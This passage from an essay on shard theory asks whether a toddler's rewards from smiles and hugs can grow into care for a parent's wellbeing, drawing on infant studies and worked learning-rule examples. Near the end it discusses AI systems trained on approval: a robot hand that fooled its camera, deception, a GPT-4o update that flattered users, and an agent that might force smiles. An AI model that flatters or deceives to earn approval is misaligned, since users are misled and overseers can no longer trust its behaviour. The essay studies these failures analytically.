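Now she is lying alone, a situation with a value of 0, and she happens to coo. Her father answers from the next room. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.875 − 0, or about 0.79. The coo gets almost as large a boost as a cuddle would have given it, even though he has not touched her and her genes need not have built a circuit for his voice.

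Harlow's monkeys seem to have learned in much the same way. He put them in a dim box where pressing a lever briefly opened a window. Monkeys that had grown up with both artificial mothers pressed as often to see the cloth mother as to see another monkey, and no more for the wire mother than for an empty room. Monkeys that had grown up with neither showed no more interest in the cloth mother than in the wire one. So the sight of the cloth mother must have gained its value from experience, most likely from contact.

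One of Harlow's monkeys was born a month early, before he had time to make a face for its cloth mother, so her head was a plain wooden ball. After 180 days with her, the monkey got two new cloth mothers with painted faces. It kept turning their heads around to see only the smooth backs, and later pulled the heads off. This is a single animal, but its behavior suggests that what a baby learns about a caregiver's face can outweigh any inborn preference for certain faces.

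The rule could also explain the still-face result. If a baby has learned to expect plenty of reward from face-to-face play and none comes, the error is negative. This could upset her even if smiles had no inborn value. The Dutch and Chinese babies' smiling fell less when their father went still than when their mother did. A learned expectation could explain that if they had played less with their fathers, though the difference could have many other causes.

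Harlow thought that learned reinforcers could not explain love, because in experiments they lose their power fairly quickly when the original reward stops, whereas affection for a mother lasts for life. In the example, the value of Nora's father's voice also falls quickly, from 0.875 to about 0.11 if he speaks three times without coming and silence has a value of 0.

But the rule changes the value of a situation only when that situation occurs. An absent mother keeps her value because the baby never experiences her without the comfort. That could explain why Harlow's monkeys still ran to the cloth mother after months apart. His test with a mother under a clear plastic box is harder to explain. The monkeys could see her but not touch her, yet they soon settled down, used the box as a base for exploring, and were nearly as calm as when they could hold her. Under the rule, the sight of her should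 have stopped helping after enough of these sessions, but Harlow ran too few to test this.

### From contact to approval

The temporal-difference rule works on any situation the brain can represent, so learned reinforcers aren't bound by Turner's limit on what genes can reach. As a newborn, Nora can represent little more than a voice. Later she can represent "he said it kindly" and "he said it because I dropped the plate", and each can acquire its own value. Kind words tend to lead to a hug or a game, and mocking ones to laughter at her expense, so once her world model distinguishes praise from mockery, she can learn to value them differently.

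A child could go from valuing contact to valuing approval in a few steps. A warm voice gains value from the cuddle that follows, the words "well done" from the warm voice, and a nod from the words. Eventually the child may find it rewarding to realize that her father is pleased with her. Only the cuddle needs an inborn circuit, so shard theory could explain this without an inborn smile detector.

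However, value shrinks along such a chain when the steps are unreliable. Suppose that praise leads to a cuddle half the time, a nod leads to praise half the time, and her father's being pleased leads to a nod half the time. With γ at 0.9, the value of praise settles at around 0.5, the nod at about 0.23 and his being pleased at about 0.10. Approval would then be a weak reward, yet many children seem to want it badly. Either it gets value from several sources, such as games, treats and the end of a scolding, or something inborn adds to its value. The rule would attach value to approval in the same way as to the sound of her father's keys in the door, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

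This account predicts that a child whose parents praise her often, but in a flat voice and with nothing pleasant to follow, will come to care less about praise than other children do. If she cared about praise just as much, that would be a reason to think approval has an inborn reward of its own.

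## How a child comes to represent what other people feel

In Turner's outline, the concepts come before the rewards, so Nora's brain must already represent something like "Dad is hurt" when her father smiles at her for bringing the blanket. Shard theory therefore has to explain how a child could form such a representation that early.

### What prediction could build

Self-supervised learning might lead Nora's brain to represent her father's tiredness because this would make him easier to predict. When he is tired, he sighs, drops his shoes in the hall and answers slowly, and later he refuses to play and cuts the bedtime story short. She could learn separately how each sign predicts each later behavior, but with ten signs and ten behaviors, that would take 100 connections. If her world model has a single variable for "Dad is tired", it needs only 20, ten from the signs to the variable and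 ten from the variable to the behaviors. When she notices a new sign, she only has to connect it to the variable to make all ten predictions. A brain that has to predict well from limited experience would probably form such a variable, even if no gene describes tiredness.

Thomas, Steele and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Infants Experience Caregiving?*, describe computational models that spell out a similar inference. The models assume that people act more or less rationally, and they use Bayes' rule to reason back from what someone does to what she wants:

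P(want | act) = P(act | want) × P(want) / P(act)

Suppose Nora's father is hungry on 20% of his trips to the kitchen, and opens the fridge on 60% of those trips and 5% of the others. When Nora sees him open it, the chance that he is hungry rises from 20% to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04), or 75%. Models of this sort match adults' judgements about other people well. But the modeller supplies the list of possible wants, whereas a baby would first have to discover that people want things.

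A child might also learn to predict people without representing their feelings. Thomas and colleagues imagine an infant who has learned only that screaming leads to a face, to being lifted and to relief. She can predict what her mother will do without knowing that her mother is a person who cares about her. Even Nora's variable for "Dad is tired" need not represent how he feels, since "Dad won't play" would predict the evening almost as well. To represent his feeling, she probably has to connect his state with something she has felt herself, such as tiredness. Pope and Turner's account doesn't include this step.

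Brain scans offer only weak support for the idea that people predict what others will do from their mental states. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, describes a study by Richardson and Saxe in which children watched a short film twice. Brain regions involved in thinking about minds responded earlier the second time, and this effect grew between the ages of three and seven. Zimmer looked for the same effect in 91 non-autistic and 30 autistic adults and did not find it. A result from three-year-olds also can't show what a one-year-old has learned by predicting.

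### The smile, the feeling and the person's wellbeing

A child who watches her father could represent three different things. The first is a cue, such as his smile. The second is a feeling, such as his happiness. He can be happy when his back is turned, and he can smile for a photograph when he isn't happy. The third is how well he is doing over time, which can differ from how he feels now. If he puts off going to the dentist, he is happier this afternoon but worse off by the winter.

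Care, as defined at the start, is concern for wellbeing. Thomas and colleagues describe the adult idea of caregiving similarly, as trying to do what is best for another person, who may not know what that is. A child who represented only cues could learn to make her father smile. If she represented his feelings, she could want him to be cheerful, and might hide a broken cup from him to keep him that way. She would need some idea of his wellbeing to want him to go to the dentist.

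Cues and feelings nearly always occur together, so an experimenter has to separate them to find out which of them a child is using, and few experiments on infants do this.

### Goals

The earliest good evidence that babies look beyond a person's movements concerns goals. In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, infants repeatedly saw a hand reach for one of two toys, such as a ball on the right rather than a bear on the left. Once they lost interest, the experimenter swapped the toys' positions. The hand then either made the same movement and grasped the bear, or made a new movement and grasped the ball. From about five months, infants looked longer when it grasped the bear, which suggests that they had expected the person to want the ball. Thomas and colleagues say that younger infants are still open to both possibilities, that the person is reaching for the object or for the place.

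The controls make it less likely that babies pass this test just by learning that hands go with balls. Infants showed no surprise when a different person reached for the bear, and they did not form the same expectation about a mechanical claw. Eight-month-olds also expect a cartoon ball that has been jumping over a barrier to stop jumping when the barrier is gone, although infants that age cannot jump. So they are not just projecting their own movements onto others, though they may have learned a lot from watching.

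Toddlers use a character's goal to anticipate where it will go. ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run joint experiments, made a cartoon in which one character chases another through a forked tunnel. In a pilot study, Zimmer and colleagues measured where 65 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months looked while the chaser was out of sight in the tunnel. The toddlers directed 68% of their first looks at the exit where the other character was hiding, compared with 69% for adults.

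### Distress and other feelings

Research on how infants understand distress mostly tests what they expect other people to do about it. In one study that Thomas and colleagues describe, infants expected an adult to go to a crying baby rather than to a pile of laundry, but had no such expectation when the baby was laughing. Other researchers used a big oval and a little oval instead of people. When the little oval cried and the big one stayed away, the infants who showed surprise were those with a secure attachment to their parent or with more responsive parents.

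Thomas's group then asked whom infants expect to do the comforting. Babies aged eight to ten months saw a puppet share an orange slice with one woman, mouth to mouth, and pass a ball back and forth with another. When the puppet cried, the babies looked first at the woman who had shared the orange, but they did not do so when a new puppet cried. The findings are preliminary. In another study, a small character danced with a large one and another small one, touching both, and then cried. Infants looked first and longest at the large character, but not if the dancers had never touched.

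A ten-month-old seems to know a lot about crying and who responds to it. But each of these results could come from a rule about crying as a cue, such as "when a small one cries, the big one who touched it comes". The infants' expectations don't show that they think the puppet feels bad, much less that this bothers them.

Repacholi and Gopnik's *Early Reasoning About Desires* (1997) comes closer to separating the feeling from the cue. An experimenter tasted crackers and raw broccoli in front of 81 toddlers aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months. She looked delighted with one food and disgusted by the other, then held out her hand and asked for some. Nearly all the children preferred crackers. The 14-month-olds gave her what they liked themselves, while the 18-month-olds tended to give her what she had liked, even when it was broccoli. She no longer looked delighted by then, so the older children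 must have remembered something about her beyond her expression, at least that she liked broccoli, although a lasting preference is not quite a feeling.

### Beliefs

Children usually pass the standard spoken test of false belief at about four. In the test, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look. To answer correctly, the child has to see that Sally believes something untrue. Scott and Baillargeon argue in *Early False-Belief Understanding* that children understand false beliefs much earlier, because they do much better, some of them in the first year of life, on tests that don't make them answer questions.

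The best-known of these tests has not replicated well. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) used an eye-tracker to record where 25-month-olds looked when someone was about to search for an object that had moved without her knowledge. Of the 20 toddlers in the analysis, 17 looked first at the place where she wrongly thought it was. FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three failed attempts to repeat the study. In one of them, only about half of the infants looked ahead to the right place even when they did not need to consider anyone's beliefs, which suggests a problem with the test as much as with the toddlers. Kaltefleiter (2022) gave 185 children a related test at ages two, three and four, and did not reproduce the original result at any age. Many four-year-olds can answer the spoken question, so eye movements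 may miss things that children know.

ManyBabies then tested an easier distinction, between knowing and not knowing. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) report on showing the forked-tunnel cartoon to 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults across 47 laboratories. The fleeing character hid in one box and then moved to the other. The chaser either saw all of this or was behind a door while it happened. A viewer who kept track of what the chaser knew should have looked at the correct exit more often when the chaser had seen the move.

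Adults did so, but the toddlers did not. They tended to look towards the hidden character in both conditions, and Zimmer reports that this tendency was stronger when the chaser knew nothing. For their first looks, the Bayes factor was 2.4, which means the data were 2.4 times as likely if the chaser's knowledge mattered as if it did not. The team had decided in advance to treat only values above 3 as substantial evidence.

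This is by far the largest test of its kind, and Baillargeon co-wrote it, so the result is hard to blame on sceptics. It still does not show that toddlers can't tell when someone doesn't know something. The chaser was away for longer in the ignorance condition, and the sequence of events was more complicated than necessary because the team wanted to reuse it in a later test of false beliefs. Other methods give more positive results. Zimmer found that 199 toddlers aged 27 months looked more at a box when a narrator said that one character "knows" the object is there than when the narrator said that another "thinks" so. This preference reversed after the narrator asked where the object was.

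*Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) describes three experiments with 118 toddlers aged 15 months. A character wanted one of two toys in separate boxes, and someone switched the toys while she was away. Two other characters then each opened one box for her. When these two had not seen the switch, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box that used to hold the toy she wanted. That character had meant to help but failed. If this result holds up, toddlers can judge someone by what she tried to do for another person rather than by the outcome.

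Most of shard theory's account of Nora doesn't depend on this dispute. She can see that her father is in pain without working out what he believes. His beliefs matter when his feelings don't match his wellbeing, for instance when he is cheerful only because he hasn't yet heard some bad news.

### Whether babies start from scratch

Infants could have learned everything described so far, because five months is plenty of time to watch people reach for things. But many developmental psychologists, most prominently Elizabeth Spelke, think that infants begin with core knowledge, inborn systems for representing things such as objects, numbers and people. Thomas and colleagues propose that infants also have an intuitive theory of caregiving before they can talk. In this theory, care is intimate, goes from the more capable person to the less capable one, and is for the recipient's benefit. The researchers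 suggest that this theory may be common to all cultures and may guide what infants learn about their own families.

These studies don't settle whether any of this is inborn. The infants had already received months of care, and nearly all of them were American, Canadian or European. The study with the ovals fits the idea that infants learn this rather well, since babies whose own parents respond to them expected the big oval to respond. But responsive parents may differ from other parents in many ways, including the genes they pass on.

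If Nora learned all this from scratch, that is consistent with shard theory's assumptions about the brain, but it leaves little time for the representation to form. Her early rewards would mostly strengthen responses to cues, and a child with less predictable parents might form the representation later, or form a different one. If she began with core knowledge, she would have the representation early. But an inborn representation of another's distress might sit in a predictable place in the brain, in which case Turner's argument that genes can't attach a reward or a penalty to it would not apply. Smiles and hugs would then be much less important. An intermediate possibility is that genes only bias what a baby learns about, as they seem to do with faces. This would speed up the learning without giving genes access to the result.

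Core knowledge of caregiving also would not lead Nora to bring her father a blanket. It would prepare her to be comforted, and perhaps to comfort a baby, but when the large character cried in the dancing experiment, infants had no consistent expectation about who would respond.

### When values begin, and when comforting does

Pope and Turner infer from their account that babies have no recognizable values until they have at least a rough world model. The newborns who changed their sucking to hear their mother's voice are hard to reconcile with this, because they had a value, in shard theory's broad sense, within three days of birth. Pope and Turner could reply that these babies had already learned the voice in the womb, or that such a preference is not yet recognizable as a value. These two possible replies make the inference very hard to refute.

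Shard theory is easier to test when applied to other people's feelings. It then predicts that children won't try to change how someone feels until they can represent that feeling, and that among children of the same age, those who pass a test like the broccoli one will be more likely to offer comfort that suits the other person. Babies understand goals long before they help anyone, which is consistent with the first prediction. But almost any theory would predict that order, because a five-month-old cannot walk over with a blanket, whatever she understands.

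Children begin to help and comfort others in their second year. By then they have long been able to represent cues and simple goals, which is enough for helping someone reach a dropped spoon. It is less certain that they can represent feelings. The broccoli experiment suggests that a child of 18 months can keep track of what someone likes after the smile has gone, but the youngest comforters may be responding only to the crying. None of these experiments tests whether a toddler has any idea of how a person is doing over weeks or months. That idea probably comes years later, because the child would need to remember the person across many moods and understand that someone can be happy now and still be in trouble. Until then, a smile can at best strengthen Nora's concern for how her father feels at the moment.

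## What the reward strengthens: the smile, the approval or the other person's happiness

Nora, now 20 months old, hands her father a toy car. He smiles, thanks her and seems to cheer up a little. If his smile gives her reward, credit assignment strengthens whatever thinking led her to hand over the car. She may have wanted to see him smile or to hear him praise her. She may simply have been handing things over, as toddlers often do. Or she may have wanted him to be happier. Only this last wish looks like the beginning of care, so to explain care with shard theory, we need a reason to think that the reward would strengthen this wish much.

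Pope and Turner's argument that shards don't aim at reward can't explain why Nora would come to care about her father's happiness rather than his smiles or praise. It rules out the thought "this will set off my smile circuit", because Nora knows nothing about her circuits. But she knows about smiles, praise and toy cars, and her thoughts about them concern the world outside her head just as much as a thought about her father's happiness does. The argument is therefore consistent with a child who cares above all about other people's smiles.

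In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward, and the thought that it would be fun to see the friends may have helped lead to the meal. So a reward for the taste of pizza can strengthen a thought about friendship, which is encouraging for a theory that tries to explain care for others using crude reward signals. But the reward presumably strengthens thoughts about the pizza too, and the example doesn't show how much it strengthens each.

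On most days Nora's four possible motives would lead her to do the same things, but they could lead to different actions when her father falls asleep on the sofa and looks cold. If she wants him to be comfortable, she might cover him with her blanket. If she wants a smile or praise, she has nothing to gain until he wakes up. The motives could also lead to different actions when he is upset but smiles for her sake. If she wanted the smile, she can go back to her toys, but if she wanted him to be happier, she still has a reason to comfort him.

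### A worked example

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule for how animals divide their learning among cues that occur together. Pope and Turner don't claim that the brain uses this rule for credit assignment, and Rescorla and Wagner meant it for predictions and not for decisions. It is useful here only as an illustration of how a learner might share out credit:

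ΔV_i = α_i(λ − ΣV)

V_i is the weight of cue i, and ΔV_i is the change in that weight after one occasion. α_i is how fast the weight changes, λ is the size of the reward, and ΣV is the total weight of all the cues present. The weights of these cues all change according to the same error, λ − ΣV, so they stop changing once their total matches the size of the reward.

Suppose Nora considers handing over the car and expects that her father will then smile and be happier. The weight of each expectation is how strongly it draws her towards the plan. Both weights start at zero, and the reward is 1. The learning rate is 0.3 for the smile's weight, because she can see the smile, and 0.1 for the happiness's weight, because she has to infer his happiness. These rates are invented. At first the smile and the happiness always occur together.

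| Occasions so far | Weight of the smile | Weight of his happiness | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

The weight on the smile grows three times as much as the weight on the happiness on every occasion, so the weights end at 0.75 and 0.25. If we swapped the rates, the final weights would swap too. As long as the smile and the happiness always occur together, Nora's experience can't correct this division, which depends entirely on which is easier for her to notice.

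Suppose that her father is sometimes too tired to be cheered up. She shows him a drawing, and he smiles politely without feeling any happier. The inborn circuit responds to the smile, so the reward arrives anyway. Only the smile is present, with a weight of 0.75, and the error of 0.25 raises it to 0.825. The next time a smile and real happiness come together, their weights total 1.075, which is more than the reward, so the smile drops to 0.80 and the happiness to 0.24. If the two kinds of occasion alternate, the weights are about 0.90 and 0.15 after ten of each, and 0.99 and 0.02 after fifty of each. They tend towards 1 and 0, because no other pair of weights predicts the reward correctly on both kinds of occasion.

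In this example, varied experience leads Nora to value the smile rather than the feeling behind it, because it separates the cue that triggers the reward from everything that merely goes along with it. Occasions when her father is happy with his back turned would also have this effect. The circuit would give her no reward, and his happiness would come to count for less in her decisions.

### Thoughts that took part in the decision

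Pope and Turner could reply that their version of credit assignment is stricter than the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which adjusts the strength of every cue present. In shard theory, reward strengthens only the computations that took part in the decision. If Nora saw that her father was sad and thought of cheering him up, without picturing his face, the smile would get no credit even though it triggered the reward.

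This rules out mere accompaniments, such as a clock that ticks whenever her father smiles, but the smile itself is much harder to rule out. A toddler's world model grew out of predicting what she will see and hear next, so her idea of a happier father probably includes his smile.

It is also hard to explain how a wish to make her father happy gets started, because the reward can strengthen that wish only if it already influenced what she did. In the juice story the baby first turns round by accident, and the first gift might be an accident too. But an accidental gift involves no thought about anyone's feelings, so the reward would mostly strengthen handing things over. It might tie this habit to her father's sadness, so that she hands him something whenever he looks sad, but a child could have that habit without preferring him to be less sad.

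On AXRP, Pope said that people's values show up partly in which plans they think of and partly in how they compare them. Someone wondering how to get a person's mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters rescuing her and doesn't think of an explosion that throws her body clear, although this would also get her out. A reward for the toy car might therefore make Nora think of "bring him something" more readily when her father is sad, or it might make her prefer plans that end with him happier.

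Suppose a girl offers an unhappy boy a toy car and he doesn't want it. If the reward had only made that kind of gift come to mind, she would have no reason to try anything else. If she preferred him to be happier, she might pat his arm or fetch her mother. A second attempt would be good evidence that she was pursuing some result, though that result could still be his smile rather than his happiness.

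### Many signs of one feeling

Another possible reply is that reward coincides more often with the other person's happiness than with any one sign of it. When Nora's father is pleased, he may smile, laugh, speak warmly or pick her up. If each of these gives her reward, he is happy every time she is rewarded, though no single sign is always present.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule does favor a cue that is always present. Suppose that there are three signs, each learning at 0.3, and that they appear one at a time, equally often and always with happiness. Happiness then gains weight on every occasion and each sign on only a third of them. Because happiness learns at a third of the speed of the signs, the signs' weights always add up to three times the weight of happiness. At the end, happiness and any one sign must also add up to 1. With n signs, this gives

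V_happiness = n / (n + 3)

Happiness ends at 0.25 with one sign, as before, at 0.5 with three and at 0.75 with nine. Real children get their rewards from affection in many forms, so this is a point in shard theory's favor. The result also fits the idea that Nora's world model has a single variable for "Dad is happy" behind all the signs.

The calculation assumes that the signs never appear without the feeling. Polite smiles break this assumption, and even infrequent ones matter. In the case with one sign, each polite smile eventually reduces the weight on his happiness by about 7.5% of its current value, provided that enough sincere smiles follow to bring the total back to 1. About nine polite smiles would halve that weight. With learning rates ten times smaller, it would take about ninety, which a toddler whose father smiles politely even when tired might see within weeks.

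However, this happens only if Nora can tell that the smile is merely polite. If she thinks it is real, her world model represents her father as happy, and his happiness keeps its weight. The example therefore implies that as children get better at spotting a forced smile, they learn to value their father's smiles rather than his happiness. That seems unlikely, and if it is false, something in the example is wrong. The inborn circuit might respond only to a full smile, with the tightening around the eyes that polite smiles often lack, in which case the reward itself would track happiness more closely. Or most of the reward might come from somewhere else.

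### What Nora learned first

Turner expects that shards tend to steer people towards whatever strengthens those shards. A shard for bananas leads a person to get more bananas, which bring more reward and strengthen the shard. If Nora's strongest early wish was to make people happy, she would look for chances to cheer people up and get plenty of practice before she met many polite smiles. Her early shards would then keep her care from weakening.

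But the smile could just as well get the early lead. Babies respond to smiles within a couple of months, whereas the broccoli experiment suggests that children begin to track what another person likes at around 18 months. By then the smile might already have a weight of 1. If so, when Nora can first represent her father's happiness as well, the error is zero, and his happiness gains 0.1 × (1 − 1) = 0 in weight. Psychologists call this blocking. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin found that rats which had learned to expect a shock after a noise learned little about a light that he later added to the noise, because the noise already predicted the shock.

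Blocking gives some support to Turner's view that the relevant concepts have to come before the rewards. Smiles seem to gain weight for Nora before she can represent feelings. If she could represent feelings first, the other person's happiness would gain at least some weight too.

A reader in another forum discussion reached a similar conclusion from a toy model of an artificial agent. The agent at first understands only the parts of its environment close to its own actions, so it builds habits around whatever nearby thing accompanies reward. Once a habit works well, a new one will replace it if it is ten times as rewarding, but not if it is only 1.1 times as rewarding. Pursuing her father's happiness would probably bring Nora no more smiles than pursuing the smiles directly, so in this model she would keep pursuing the smiles. The reader thought the model applied mainly to agents that don't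 yet plan strategically, which seems to describe a toddler.

Someone else in that discussion doubted that the order of learning matters so much, and pointed out that whether a child loves her family doesn't depend strongly on what her primary school teaches. That is surely true, but a child starting school has already been learning from smiles for about five years, so the example is weak evidence about how much the order of learning matters for a baby.

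### Rewards that follow the real feeling

A more promising reply is that many of Nora's rewards depend on how her father really feels. When he is happy, he plays for longer and agrees to another story. When he is only being polite, he smiles at the drawing and goes back to his phone. So his happiness can lead to rewards for her even when she hasn't seen him smile.

Adding such occasions to the example changes the outcome. Suppose that a smile alone, happiness alone and the two together are equally common, and that each brings a reward of 1. Both weights then settle at about 0.67 on average, whatever the learning rates. If the rewards add up, so that a smile together with real happiness brings 2, each weight settles at 1. Blocking no longer keeps the weight on happiness at zero, since the smile can't account for a reward that comes without it. This reply works better than the others because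 here his happiness does bring reward, so more varied experience helps.

Other animals may benefit from each other's happiness in a similar way. Michon, Packheiser and colleagues (2023), in *Sharing Positive Affective States Amongst Rodents*, review evidence that rodents can perceive and share the positive emotions of other members of their species, and prefer actions that promote them. They argue that these tendencies may have selfish benefits, for instance because an animal can gain information by approaching a contented one. This argument is about why evolution kept the tendencies, so it doesn't show that each animal learns them from reward. But it makes it more plausible that another's good mood often goes along with good things for those nearby.

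The most direct evidence that reward can attach to another person's feelings comes from adults. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025) reports four online experiments with 1,500 Americans. Participants learned about another person whose state of mind predicted whether the participant would win or lose money. For some participants, the other person's happiness predicted a win, and for others it predicted a loss. Those in the first group later reported more empathy towards that person in new situations. The values participants had learned also influenced whether they made choices that helped others.

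A participant who had only learned to like one particular cue would have had no reason to respond to the new situations. Leor Hackel, one of the researchers, compared the effect to Pavlov's dog in an article by his university's USC Dornsife college. According to the article, the effect was "subtle but meaningful" and lasted when there was no more money to win. The experiments therefore support a step that shard theory depends on, from a crude personal reward to a value attached to someone else's state of mind.

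They support it for people who could already represent happiness, but they don't show whether a toddler's reward would attach to her father's happiness or to his face. The difference may also have arisen partly because people whose interests conflicted with the other person's learned to feel less for someone whose good moods cost them money, while everyone else's feelings changed little.

Even for Nora, the credit problem returns in another form. If her father plays with her whenever he is happy, the reward could strengthen "make him happy" or "get him to play". The two no longer go together when he is happy about something that doesn't involve her, such as a long phone call with an old friend. A parent's low mood is also sometimes more rewarding for the child. An exhausted father may let her watch cartoons all afternoon, and if she learned only from what followed his moods, she might come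 to like it when he is tired.

### Hugs, joy and candy

Two experiments from the 1960s tried to teach children to value an adult's pleasure. In 1965 Justin Aronfreed and Vivian Paskal gave girls aged six to eight a box with two levers. One lever sometimes produced candy, and the other sometimes turned on a red light. In one group, whenever the light came on, an adult smiled, exclaimed happily and hugged the child. In a second group she showed joy without hugging the child, and in a third she hugged the child without showing joy. Later only the adult could see the light. She still showed joy when it came on but no longer hugged anyone, so the girls had to choose between candy for themselves and pleasure for her.

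Most of the girls who had experienced the joy and the hug together chose the light more often than the candy, while the girls in the other two groups mostly preferred the candy. We would expect this if the adult's joy had become a learned reinforcer by being paired with contact, the strongest of Nora's inborn rewards. There is reason to be cautious about the study, because Aronfreed and Paskal never published their manuscript and psychologists know it mainly from summaries such as the one in Aronfreed's 1968 book *Conduct and Conscience*.

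A larger experiment with a similar design supports the same conclusion. In *Training Charity in Children*, Bryan and Midlarsky (1967) assigned 160 girls in first to fourth grade to ten kinds of training. The girls gave up M&M candies when they had a warm relationship with the experimenter and she also said how much their sacrifice pleased her. Neither warmth alone nor expressions of pleasure alone worked better than no training.

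Both experiments make it likely that a child can come to value an adult's pleasure enough to give up candy for it, but neither separates the pleasure from its expression. In Aronfreed and Paskal's test, the adult reacted to the light out loud, so the girls may have been working for the exclamation and the smile. A more precise test would let the girls know that the light pleased the adult but keep her silent and out of sight.

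Bryan and Midlarsky came closer to this when they also gave the girls a chance to donate anonymously. How much a girl gave anonymously was closely related to her earlier training. A girl who gives anonymously isn't expecting a smile, at least not for that gift. But she may have learned that good girls give things away, which is a more sophisticated version of "hand things over". Bryan and Midlarsky concluded that the girls had temporarily internalized a norm of self-sacrifice, which falls short of concern for whoever got the candy.

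An adult's smile can also make people more helpful when it comes before the help rather than after it. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* describes experiments in which smiling faces increased helping and cooperation between people who met only once. The review suggests that happy faces may be cues that attract people, and notes that even two-day-old babies look longer at happy faces than at fearful or neutral ones. So if Nora is more generous when her father is smiling, this doesn't prove that earlier smiles strengthened her generosity. But the immediate effect of a cheerful adult can't fully explain the candy experiments, because joy without warmth did not make Bryan and Midlarsky's girls more generous.

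Approval may give a child information as well as pleasure. Ho (2015) contrasts two ways a learner could interpret a reward, using the example of a girl called Eve whose parents give her a sticker for using the toilet. Eve could see stickers as treats and try to collect as many as possible, or she could take the sticker as a signal that she did the right thing, which is what her parents intend. In Ho's experiments, people trained a virtual animal, and their feedback fitted the second interpretation better than the first.

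If Nora takes a smile as a signal that she did the right thing, what she learns depends on what she thinks she did. Her father could help by saying "You cheered me up!" and not just "Good girl!" With feedback about preferences, which Pope discussed on AXRP, he could approve of her motive as well as her act. But this only works if the child understands some language and can think about why she does things, so it can't explain how care begins. Her father also still has to guess her motive from what he sees.

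### Rewarding the appearance of kindness

If parents can reward only what they see, children might learn to appear kind. A critic raised this worry in the discussion of Pope and Turner's main essay. The critic compared shard theory with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which engineers train an AI system on people's judgements of its behavior. If someone's action misleads other people into thinking she has been kind, and they reward her for it, the reward will strengthen whatever led to the action. The critic mentioned a robot hand that seemed to pick up an object because it had moved between the object and the camera. In another example, a programmer who mentions a possible security flaw may alarm the users, and so learn to keep quiet next time. The critic thought this problem was bearable among people only because they can't reliably deceive one another.

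One of the essay's authors replied that credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that produced an action, and these need not include any thought of deceiving, even if an observer would call the action deceptive. If Nora tells her father that she has put her toys away, having forgotten the ones under the sofa, his praise doesn't teach her to lie, because she wasn't thinking of deceiving him. The author also thought that the programmer's story showed one pressure towards deception in one kind of situation, and that anyone who predicts trouble from such pressures should compare the prediction with how people turn out.

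The reply seems right about deception, but it doesn't remove the worry. The critic had already said that the result might be a habit of seeking approval, or of giving to charities without asking whether they do any good, rather than a general tendency to deceive. Those habits don't require dishonesty, and a smile could strengthen them. Toddlers lie badly, which is some comfort in Nora's case. Her father will see through most of her attempts to look good, so his approval may follow her real motives more closely while her shards are forming than it would later.

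Comparing the theory with how people turn out also supports it less than the author may have expected. Another commenter pointed out that sociopaths grow up in the same society as everyone else and get feedback from the same sort of people, yet they don't come to care about others. The commenter suspected that inborn rewards make a large difference, but said nobody knows what those rewards are and withheld judgement on shard theory until somebody specifies them. Shard theory could explain the difference by sociopaths' weak response to smiles or touch, but that would be a guess.

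Language models provide a partial comparison, because companies train them in part on people's approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had begun to flatter users and agree with their bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the reward that limited flattery. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that users rated the flattering answers as better. So a learner rewarded for approval can drift towards pleasing people even when that doesn't help them. But a language model first learns from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery to imitate, and the person rating an answer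 usually sees only that answer. Nora's father lives with her, so he can still respond to what she did when he finds the toys under the sofa.

Turner asked in 2022 what would go wrong if someone watched a powerful AI agent through a webcam and pressed a reward button whenever its activities made them smile. He expected the agent to develop a range of influences on its behavior, each active in certain situations, such as a tendency to tell a joke when somebody is near. He thought the common answer, that the agent would end up paralyzing the person's face into a smile, assumed far too much because it treats smiles as the only thing the agent would come to care about. He was 80% confident that it would be very hard to train an agent that, on reflection, cared only about a simple quantity like the number of happy people, and not also about oddities like how often it had to look at a cube in a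 blue room.

Some readers disagreed. One argued that training favors compact solutions, so the agent would end up with a few simple aims and a general ability to pursue them. Another said that a reward for smiles could strengthen many things, including making people think that all is well. Turner admitted that he didn't know what would happen, and he presented his question as a way to show how little anyone understood about how rewards lead to values.

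His own expectation is probably the most reasonable one for Nora too. She would come to want smiles and praise, like giving people things and, to some extent, want her father to be happy. The worked example gives a similar answer as long as the smile and the happiness occur together, with 0.75 for one and 0.25 for the other. The proportions matter a great deal for a child's character, but the ones here come from rates that had to be made up.

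Researchers could try to measure the proportions. A participant in the discussion of Turner's question proposed searching an AI system's training history for the episodes in which new behavior appeared, since the finished network would be much harder to interpret. With toddlers, this would mean recording the same children at home over many months and noting each time they gave something or comforted someone, how the other person reacted and what the child did next. The informative occasions would be those when the child got a smile but the other person was plainly still unhappy, or when the person felt better but didn't show it. If a child at first stopped helping once she got the smile but later kept helping after it, her goal would have changed, and the recordings might show which rewards came just before the change.

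## From wanting a reaction to caring, and for whom

Suppose that smiles, hugs and games have given Nora some wish for her father to be happier, as well as a wish to see him smile. She may still not care about him in the sense defined at the start.

### When a wish counts as care

Nora's wish for her father's happiness counts as care if it still affects what she does when he is asleep and can't react, when he may never find out what she did for him, or when he is a hundred miles away and nothing in the room reminds her of him.

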